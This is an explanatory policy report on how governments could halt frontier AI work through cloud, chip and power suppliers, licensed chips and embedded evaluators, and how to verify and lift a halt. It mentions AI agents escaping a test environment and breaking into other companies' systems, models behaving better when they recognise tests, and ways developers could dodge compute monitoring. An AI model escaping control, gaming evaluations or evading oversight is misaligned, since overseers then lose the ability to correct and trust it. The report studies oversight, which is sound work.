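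## Going through cloud and compute providers

An order to a developer works only if the developer is able and willing to carry it out. A company might refuse, collapse or lose control of its systems, and a thief running stolen weights on rented servers will not obey a government order. Officials could then turn to the businesses that supply the computing: the chip maker, the data center owner, the cloud company and the power company. Some of these suppliers could stop a large training run within minutes, but they could do much less about a single copy of a model. Almost no law written for AI gives officials power over any of these suppliers.

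### What each supplier can see and cut

Nvidia designs most of the chips that frontier developers use, and a few factories make them, mostly ones owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Buyers install the chips in data centres. Some data-centre owners provide only space, electricity and cooling for their tenants' machines, while cloud companies rent out time on their own machines.

| Supplier | What it can see | What it can cut | How fast | Who else suffers |
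|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Who bought its chips | Future deliveries, repairs and software updates | Months | Few people, if it refuses one buyer |
| Data-centre owner | Electricity use, heat and network connections | Power, cooling or network links to a hall | Minutes | Other tenants of the same hall |
| Cloud company | The account, the chips it uses and for how long | Single machines or the whole account | Minutes | The developer's own customers, if the same account serves them |
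| Power company | The site's total electricity use | The site's supply | Minutes, unless generators take over | Everyone who uses the building |

These times cover only the technical step. A supplier would also need to check that the order was genuine and ask its lawyers what it required.

The chip maker can do the least in an emergency. Installed chips work without the maker's permission, so refusing further deliveries would delay the developer's next cluster but not stop the current run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that governments allow companies to accumulate advanced chips only if they follow the rules. A developer that needs new chips every year would then have a strong reason to obey.

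The power company sees only the total load. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, which a utility would hardly notice. A run on 100,000 H100 chips is much easier to see, since the chips alone would draw up to 70 megawatts, at up to 700 watts each. However, other heavy computing can produce a similar load, and Ansari found no published study of how often it is mistaken for AI training based on power readings.

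Cutting a data centre's grid power also may not shut it down, because most data centres have generators. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused dozens of data centres to switch to their own supplies almost simultaneously. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and its operators had to act quickly to keep it stable. An official who wanted to disconnect a large site would have to deal with the generators and warn the grid operator first.

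The cloud company is best placed to carry out a halt order because its billing records show which account uses which chips, and it can suspend a customer as it would for not paying. To halt a run, it could disable the account's keys so that nobody could start new machines, then shut down the ones in use.

The checkpoints would still be in the account's storage, and the developer could copy them to another provider within minutes. An order should therefore require the cloud company to block copying before it stops the machines. The company may not know which files are checkpoints, particularly if the customer has encrypted them, although files of a terabyte or more would be a good clue. Freezing all the storage would be simpler but could cut off products unrelated to the run.

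### Rented machines and the developer's own

Officials can order both a developer and its compute provider to stop a run, unless the developer owns the machines and there is no separate provider. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips and trains its models on them, largely in its own data centres. If Google refused an order to stop a run, a second order to its cloud business would go to the same company.

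Officials could still approach the power company or the network operators. Disconnecting a site from the internet would cut off its customers and stop AI agents running there from reaching the outside world, but it would not stop a training run whose data and chips were all inside. To go further, officials would need the legal power to enter the building and the staff to shut the machines down safely.

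Developers that rent their computing do not always have an independent supplier either. Amazon, for example, sells computing to Anthropic and owns a stake in it. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 showed that such ties do not always keep a supplier quiet, but a cloud company that has invested in a developer still has a reason to contest an order against it. A cloud company that sells a competing model might welcome the order. In both cases, a clear legal duty would matter more than the supplier's goodwill.

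Barnett recommends that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent from large cloud companies instead. Most users would keep their access, and the hardware would stay in a few places that officials can find. This would help against small groups running dangerous models but do little about the largest developers, which can afford their own sites.

### What cloud companies can know about their customers

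*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, develops the idea of using cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries. It proposes that they secure AI systems, keep records for governments, verify what customers are doing, and act against those who break the rules. Ansari reports that Heim and colleagues considered keeping records and suspending accounts highly feasible, because companies already do both. Verification was harder, since a cloud company could not confirm the details of a customer's work without looking at the customer's code or data.

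The US government had already begun to build something like this. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The department proposed the rules in January 2024, but they were not final when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Ansari cites the order as evidence that reporting by cloud companies is workable, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests because the companies never had to comply with the proposed rules.

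The same order required reports on any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, with fast connections between its machines. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ a second at peak, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach that threshold. A developer with 90,000 would not have had to report its cluster, though it could finish the 145-day run from the earlier example in 161 days.

Counting chip-hours would close that gap. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Heim in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without examining the customer's data. At the H100's useful speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes

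10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours.

If the warning came at half that figure, a developer using 100,000 chips would trigger it in 35 hours. To avoid any warning, the developer would have to split the whole run, about 347 million chip-hours, among about 100 accounts without anyone connecting them. Training a smaller model is easier to hide. One analysis that Ansari cites calculated that someone could disguise BLOOM's training as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

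The accounts can be connected only if cloud companies know who is behind them. Customer-identification rules, modelled on those for banks, would make the companies ask for the real owners, the key staff and the purpose of the work. A customer turned away by one provider could still try another, unless the providers shared information. *Beyond Training* adds that checks on rented computing cover a whole account, while a company that hosts a model can trace each request to a verified user. A halt aimed at one abuser is therefore easier to carry out when the provider hosts the model than when it only rents out the machines.

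Software can also guess what a customer is doing from power use, network traffic and chip activity. In cooperative tests, classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy. But if 10 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, it will flag about 60 jobs, of which only about 10 are training. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on customers who are trying to fool them. An official could use a classifier's result as a reason to ask questions, but should not base an order on it alone.

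### What the law allows

None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey provides for stopping a running AI agent through its servers, chips or power supply. The closest powers either govern something else or never took effect.

Export controls have a real effect on who gets advanced chips. The Commerce Department has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. The rules govern who can acquire chips, as Perez points out, and do not let officials switch off chips that someone already has. They also do not apply when an American company buys chips for a data centre in Texas, because nothing leaves the country. The June 2026 directive reached an American developer only by treating foreigners' access to its models as an export.

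A foreign company that cannot buy restricted chips may be able to rent them in another country. A remote access bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 would extend export controls to such rentals, but it still needs the Senate's approval. If it became law, officials could use it to make a cloud company end an existing rental, though it would help with halts only when the customer was foreign.

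Another bill, the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known address. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that answers within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Officials could use a chip's location to work out which government could act against it, but verifying the location would not stop the chip from running.

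California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, came closest to requiring compute providers to stop a customer's work. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator of a large computing cluster would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train such a model, and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. But the bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown.

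The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite gap. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but the order would go to the company that operates the AI system. A cloud company that sells access to someone else's model might count as offering that system, but one that only rents out machines probably would not.

A court order may reach further. In American federal courts, an injunction binds the defendant and also anyone who knows about it and actively helps the defendant break it. If a court ordered a developer to stop a run, a cloud company that knowingly kept the run going could face a contempt charge. The company would argue that supplying ordinary services is not active help, and the result would depend on how precisely the injunction described the run.

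Perez proposes letting the agency that oversees an AI system directly order compute providers, model hosts and the gateways that carry agents' requests to interrupt a particular activity when serious harm is imminent. He also wants every company whose help would be needed to stop a system to be party to an interruption plan before the system goes into use. The EU AI Act requires a provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on technical access and assistance, but it does not set out their duties to one another when the system has to stop.

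Companies can cooperate without a legal duty. After the Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus firms, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. A participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Such cooperation would be harder to sustain in a halt that threatened a supplier's largest customer, because every member of the Conficker group wanted to defeat the worm.

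### Chips that need permission to run

All these routes fail if officials do not know where the chips are or cannot reach the people who control them. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes chips that stop unless an authority keeps renewing their permission. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control some essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. The process has four steps:

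1. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the authority.
2. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and, if it matches, increases its usage allowance.
4. The block deducts one from the allowance for each operation, and stops its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero.

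Each licence uses a different number, so nobody can reuse an old one. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The authority halts the chip by no longer signing licences. This works even on a chip in an unknown building with no internet connection, where it would not receive a command to switch off.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not stop legitimate users. The chips would therefore keep working for days after the authority refused to renew, which is far too slow to stop an AI agent in the middle of a break-in. The allowance is also measured in operations rather than hours, so a developer expecting a refusal could leave its chips switched on but idle and save the remaining operations for its most important run.

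The switch would not detect what a chip was computing. Refusing a licence to a cluster would stop the forbidden run, but also any other work on it, such as hospital software. *Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a more specific licence that names a model, a budget and a period. The hardware can enforce the budget only in units it can count, such as operations, tokens or running time. It could not judge whether the work was harmful, so people would still have to decide that.

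A design by researchers at RAND, an American research institute, would slow unlicensed chips to 1% of their normal speed instead of stopping them. At that speed, the 145-day training run would take about 40 years. Running a finished model needs much less computing power, and 800 slowed chips would still have roughly the output of eight at full speed.

Petrie's design relies on the number of blocks for security, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the parts of the chip that the blocks control. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million of the 80 billion on an H100, or under 0.5%. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too low once designers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage. He says a government laboratory could open and alter individual chips, but doing this to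 thousands would be uneconomic, so he worries more about someone inserting a flaw at the design stage or in the factory.

A thief who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use a key. The licensing service would also have to be very reliable. Petrie calculates that a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, at two licences per block per day, would need about 23,000 licences a second.

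### How ready the technology is

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave the tools for a halt preliminary grades for technological readiness. "High" means that a tool faces no technological hurdles, "medium" that real-world use needs significant effort, and "low" that the tool has no working prototype. Ansari made a similar assessment in April 2026 on a different scale.

| Tool | Barnett and colleagues | Ansari |
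|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High | Possible now with trade data; a full registry is near-term |
| Inspecting data centres | High | Possible now |
| Controls at the data centre, including classifying workloads from outside | High | Classifying is possible now with cooperative customers |
| Moving AI chips into registered data centres | Medium | Not graded |
| Verifying a chip's location | Low, for hardware methods | Near-term for software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
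| Chips that need a licence to run | Low | Needs research |

The tools that work now all depend on people who know where the chips are and can get to them, and the tool that would work without that knowledge is the least ready. A high readiness grade describes only the technology. Inspecting a data centre requires no new technology, for example, but an inspector still needs a legal right to enter.

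A faster route might use existing chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that chips with certain common security features, apparently including the H100, could support licences within a year if their firmware, the low-level software that controls them, were changed. Someone with physical access and expensive equipment might still defeat this. More than a year after that estimate, Barnett and colleagues gave controls of this kind their lowest grade.

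Building the controls into new chips would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began now, the system would be ready between about 2032 and the end of 2034. Developers could keep using older chips without licences, even after the system was ready.

### Whether the leverage is shrinking

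Going through suppliers is attractive because there are few of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the controlled nuclear goods it compares them with each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. Barnett adds that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. An official who wanted to stop a frontier training run could therefore start with those data centres.

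The same concentration helps a regulator much less in stopping people from running a finished model. Someone renting a few chips to run it would look to a cloud company like any other small customer, and someone who owned the chips would have no provider that the regulator could order to cut them off.

Foreign providers also limit this leverage. If an American cloud company suspended a developer's account, the developer could move a checkpoint to a provider elsewhere, as long as it had copied the file before losing access. It would need enough free chips there, so a frontier run would be harder to move than a small one. A government could ask its allies to enforce the same order, but a provider in a country that refused could still take the customer.

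Barnett argues that governments are losing this leverage and may not notice when they have lost it. Chips are spreading through smuggling and legal sales. Even if most remain in known places, the untracked remainder may become large enough for a dangerous training run. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power such a run needs. He considers the spread of chips difficult to reverse and improvements in algorithms almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget them.

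Start-ups have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari. One project's machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, so the traffic did not look much like that of a single cluster. Such a run has no central data centre to shut down. But 10 billion parameters is about a hundredth the size of the largest open models, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier. Barnett suggests capping the memory of clusters that governments do not monitor, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but concedes that skilled opponents might evade the providers' checks.

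Chip manufacturing could also become less concentrated. China is investing heavily in its own industry, and Ansari reports conflicting assessments of its progress. According to one, its manufacturing is generations behind in important areas, while according to another, its chips are approaching the performance of recent Western designs. He also cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by speeding up the rival's own development. An official who threatens to restrict chip supply may therefore make the same threat less effective next time.

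These trends matter most for a worldwide ban that has to last for years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" for that purpose. It would combine controls inside chips, a system for tracking chips and their users, and legal limits on exports and production. The paper argues that the whole system would probably fail without any one of these. Countries would have to build all of this before the leverage disappears, and the chip controls alone may take until the 2030s.

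To stop one known developer for a few weeks, a government needs only a law that covers the developer's cloud company or data-centre landlord, and someone there who can act on the order. The spread of small clusters would not help the developer much, because a frontier run still needs tens of thousands of closely networked chips.

### Privacy and abuse of power

Enforcing a halt through suppliers requires them to monitor their customers. A cloud company that identifies customers and studies their workloads learns about their business plans, and it may compete with them. Monitoring also raises civil-liberties objections, and European privacy law may restrict what a provider can pass to an American agency. Supporters reply that billing records and chip-hour totals reveal much less than a customer's data and are enough to find a very large training run.

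Secure hardware might eventually let a customer prove a fact about its work, such as the total computation it used, without revealing anything else. The H100 already has a protected area that could support this. But the versions Ansari reviewed did not work across several chips, so they could not be used to prove facts about a frontier training run. Until they can, an authority that wants more certainty has to use more intrusive checks.

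Power over the chips themselves is a more serious worry. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* points out that whoever holds the signing key in effect governs every chip that depends on it. An oppressive government could cut off its critics. Large AI companies might influence the rules to keep out competitors, and countries that import chips would depend on the few that make them, above all the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for many of these proposals, inspects nuclear plants with their governments' consent and cannot switch them off remotely.

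The usual reply is to divide the key among several governments. How well that works depends on how many have to agree. If five governments held parts of the key and all five had to sign each licence, nobody could secretly authorise a forbidden run, but any one government could halt everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If only three of the five had to sign, at least three would have to refuse to cause a halt. That would protect users better against one hostile government, but one government with good evidence of danger could not stop the chips by itself.

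Orders to cloud companies concentrate less power, because the machines run unless someone gives a reason to stop them. A customer can challenge the order in court, and other customers are unaffected if the order names the right account. Barnett and colleagues accept that even their more targeted controls would greatly expand governments' authority over AI. They argue that waiting until dangerous systems are in use would require much more invasive measures, which might not work. How strong that argument is depends on how likely such systems are. The case for a narrow emergency power over cloud companies is easier to accept, since it rests on risks that have already appeared, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' systems.

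## Checking that a halt holds and deciding when to lift it

Whether a halt order goes to a developer or to its cloud company, the authority must check that the activity has stopped and decide when it may resume. Checking mostly means establishing facts, such as whether a particular job ran on a particular day. Deciding when to lift the order is much harder because it requires predicting how a model will behave, and researchers have no agreed way to do that.

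### Evidence for each target

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses | Does the developer have to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test queries from outside | Customers no longer get answers | Use by staff, or by a few favoured customers | No |
| Chip allocation and billing records | Which account held which chips, and for how long | What the chips computed | Not if a cloud company holds the records |
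| Job logs | Which run used which chips and checkpoint | Jobs that someone left out or mislabelled | Yes |
| Power readings | Whether the chips are busy | Which job they are doing | Not if the power company or landlord supplies them |
| Access logs | Which staff and AI agents used the model | Copies running outside the logged systems | Yes |
| Staff interviews | Habits and shortcuts that nobody wrote down | Whatever staff do not know or dare not say | Usually |
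| Whistleblowers | Breaches that managers hide | Breaches that nobody notices | No |

Officials can send test queries to a public service without the company's help, as Simon Willison did with Fable 5. But testing one account reveals little about the others. If 299 customers chosen at random all fail to get an answer, officials can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accounts still have access, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. A sample of that size would probably reveal a region that engineers had forgotten to switch off but miss a dozen favoured customers among millions.

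A company could also keep serving the model under another name. To check for this, officials could record the model's answers to a set of unusual questions before the halt, then ask the same questions of the models that remain. A close match would justify asking for the company's records but would not prove a breach, because models from one company often resemble each other.

To check that a training run has stopped, officials need records they can compare. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example provides 2.4 million chip-hours a day. Suppose the developer's job logs show 1.9 million chip-hours of permitted work and 300,000 of idle time. The unexplained 200,000 chip-hours equal a full day's use of about 8,300 chips, nearly as many chips as that example's two weeks of reinforcement learning needed. There may be an innocent explanation, but officials would know to ask about the gap.

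This comparison works only if the total comes from someone other than the developer. A cloud company can supply it for rented machines. If the developer owns the chips, officials have to count them in person or estimate the total from power use. Power readings are most useful when the order requires the chips to stand idle, because idle chips use far less power than busy ones.

A developer could also alter its logs later. To make such changes detectable, an order could require the developer to send the authority a hash of each day's logs. The hash would not reveal what the logs contain, but it also would not reveal whether an entry was false from the start.

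The company holds almost all the evidence about internal use, and there is a lot of it. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or hard to understand. Inspectors checking a halt would have a narrower task, mainly looking for any use after the deadline.

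Staff may know about breaches that were never logged, but they have to feel safe talking about them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

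Barnett and colleagues gave whistleblower channels their highest grade for technological readiness, but staff also need legal protection. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general or a federal authority, but an evaluator invited in by the company is neither of these.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could collect some of this evidence. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. An auditor checking whether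 safeguards work would notice a breach of a halt order only if the company had also given them the relevant logs.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that six METR staff had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public.

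METR published its first results under this arrangement on 5 November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Such redactions would matter less for a halt, because METR could confirm that a run had stopped at a certain hour without revealing how the run worked.

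OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine. The non-profit laboratory Transluce set out its own terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk, including how far AI speeds up the company's research | Redactions, and some data off limits |
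| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model behaviour and safeguards | Partnership at an early stage |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI can withhold information and selects the staff to interview |
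| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks from early December | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models during training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

By December 2026, outsiders had broad access at one company and narrower access at another. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access at OpenAI, but Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but argues that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

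The restrictions on talking to staff would matter most during a halt. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, explains that if an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo Research, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a secret training run would be unlikely to use that route. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to talk to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

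Transluce will deliver its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a regulator would have to ask for them. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models, so outsiders would learn least about the models that a halt to internal use would cover.

A halt order could appoint evaluators already on site as the authority's inspectors, with a duty to report to it and access that the company could not narrow. This would save time because the company has already cleared them for security. The weakness is that the company chose them. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially, but there is no settled system for funding them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over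 five years. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing, equipment and workspace.

### Evidence that officials can demand

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, so it does not have to rely on evaluators chosen by the companies. It can also request access to source code. Under Article 91, it can require the model's provider to hand over documents and information by a set date, and a provider that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

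Neither article lets officials enter a data centre, so they would rely mainly on what the company sent them to check a halt. They could still ask for job logs and billing records covering the same days and look for gaps.

The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath, as well as order audits and inspections. The bill would also exempt companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information laws. Congress would receive a report on each order, but the public might never see the evidence that a company had complied.

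Lawsuits also produce evidence, though slowly. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. That evidence could help establish whether the company had obeyed an earlier halt, but it would come too late to enforce a two-week one.

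### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

Aviation has a well-developed way of ending a halt. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft within two days. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waited until 13 March to ground it, after satellite data and wreckage indicated similarities between the two flights.

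The FAA's emergency order on the Boeing 737 MAX barred passenger flights but allowed permits for flights to storage, maintenance and testing, so Boeing could keep working on the fault. Investigators traced both crashes largely to software called MCAS, which could push the nose down repeatedly when one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

In August 2020 the FAA published its proposed repair for public comment. Under the final version, MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time they indicate a problem, and cannot overpower the pilots. Airlines also had to move some wiring, test each aircraft's sensors and fly it without passengers before using it again. Pilots needed new training. FAA administrator Steve Dickson flew the repaired aircraft himself before signing the order that ended the grounding on 18 November 2020, 20 months after it began.

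Passenger flights did not resume that day because each airline first had to repair its aircraft and get its training approved. For the roughly 450 aircraft that Boeing had built but not delivered, the FAA issued the airworthiness certificates itself instead of delegating the job to Boeing. American Airlines resumed passenger flights on 29 December. European regulators cleared the aircraft in January 2021, while Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

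At the inspection stage, one set of tests can cover every copy of an AI model because the copies are identical, whereas each aircraft has its own wiring and sensors. Inspectors can compare hashes to confirm that a server holds the version that passed. However, the tools, passwords and monitors around each copy differ, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Inspectors would therefore need to check every service and internal system that uses the model.

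Faults are also harder to diagnose in AI models than in aircraft. Engineers could read the MCAS design and identify the flaw, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Investigators can usually establish what an AI agent did, but only sometimes why. An authority may therefore have to accept a repair that limits the behaviour without removing its cause.

### What an AI order should specify

None of the forty instruments Perez surveyed fully specifies what a company must preserve after a stop or when it may resume. The table sets out what an order would need, using the example of an agent that escaped a test environment.

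| Element | Boeing 737 MAX | AI halt order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two crashes with similar flight paths | An agent reached the internet from a closed test on a stated date |
| Preserved evidence | Flight recorders and wreckage | Weights, checkpoints, and logs of the agent's actions and the company's response |
| Test for the repair | Software reviews and test flights | No escape in a stated number of attempts designed by outsiders |
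| Decision-maker | FAA administrator | A named official, with a deputy |
| Review date | None; the order lasted until the FAA lifted it | Every 14 days, for example |
| Appeal | Federal appeals court | A court that can rule within days, with the order in force meanwhile |

A stated trigger also limits the order, because the company then knows which fault to repair. Without one, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a repair is enough, as happened with Fable 5.

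The test needs enough runs to detect a rare escape. Suppose the agent escaped in one run out of 1,000. To be 95% confident that the repaired system escapes less often than that, testers need about 3,000 runs without an escape, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If the agent escapes once during the test, they need about 4,750 runs in total. At eight hours a run and 500 runs at a time, 3,000 runs would take two days, well within a 14-day review period.

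A test justifies confidence only if it resembles real use. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has merely taught a model to do well on alignment benchmarks. Outsiders should therefore write the tests, and the developer should not see them or train on them beforehand.

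Cotra's broader objection is that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety even though there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. This objection applies much more to lifting a halt than to checking that it holds. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or disprove specific claims by developers. Evaluators can already test the claim that nobody has used a checkpoint since Friday, but not the claim that a model will not try to escape.

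If an authority cannot be sure that a repair worked, it can lift the halt in stages, as the NRC did when it first let Peach Bottom run at only 35% power. A model could return to isolated tests first, then to a few monitored staff, then to known customers. The order would have to require approval for each step.

The review date should force officials to justify the order again, as Perez recommends. If the order expires automatically, a slow official could end a necessary halt by accident, but if it continues by default, a company could remain shut down because nobody reviewed the order. A drafter could allow one automatic extension of a few days and require a signed decision with reasons after that. The court would also have to act quickly. In *Hornbeck*, a judge blocked the first drilling moratorium within about a month, which would be too slow for a two-week order.

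### Lifting too early and halting on thin evidence

Regulators can also let a dangerous activity continue while they wait for a repair, which has much the same effect as lifting a halt too early. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a repair, the fault might cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A second MAX crashed three months later. OpenAI's August restart may have been a smaller mistake of this kind, given what its agent did in September.

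An official deciding whether to halt an activity can compare the expected harm with the cost of halting. The two-week halt in the earlier example cost the developer $67 million if its chips stood idle. If an accident would cause $1 billion of damage, the halt would be worthwhile if it had more than a 6.7% chance of preventing the accident. Including customers' losses would raise that threshold, while including a risk to lives would lower it. Officials have to guess the chance of prevention, and they may feel pressure to overestimate it after an accident and underestimate it when a large company is losing money.

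Even well-informed people can disagree about whether a danger threshold has been crossed. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had access to a private version of the August 2026 report and other internal data. It agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. If crossing that threshold had triggered a compulsory halt, the company could have contested the order on reasonable grounds. A threshold that depends on judgement is better suited to triggering an inspection, while an emergency halt should depend on an event officials can prove.

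Perez's study of incidents suggests that people often fail to stop harmful AI. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 cases he selected from some 1,400 incidents. Two language models from different laboratories independently classified each one, following a protocol he had fixed in advance.

The fixed protocol prevented Perez from adjusting his categories to suit the results. Using two models guards against the quirks of either one, but less so against errors they share, which are likely because developers train language models on similar text. The sample is also uneven because companies have little reason to publicise a system they switched off before it hurt anyone. The true share of harmful systems that somebody stops may therefore be higher than one in five.

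The study covers only cases of harm, so it cannot show how often authorities halt harmless systems. Nobody has a comparable count of mistaken halts. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to tell Congress what prompted each order. If the reports also recorded what investigators later found, officials could learn how often their evidence was wrong.
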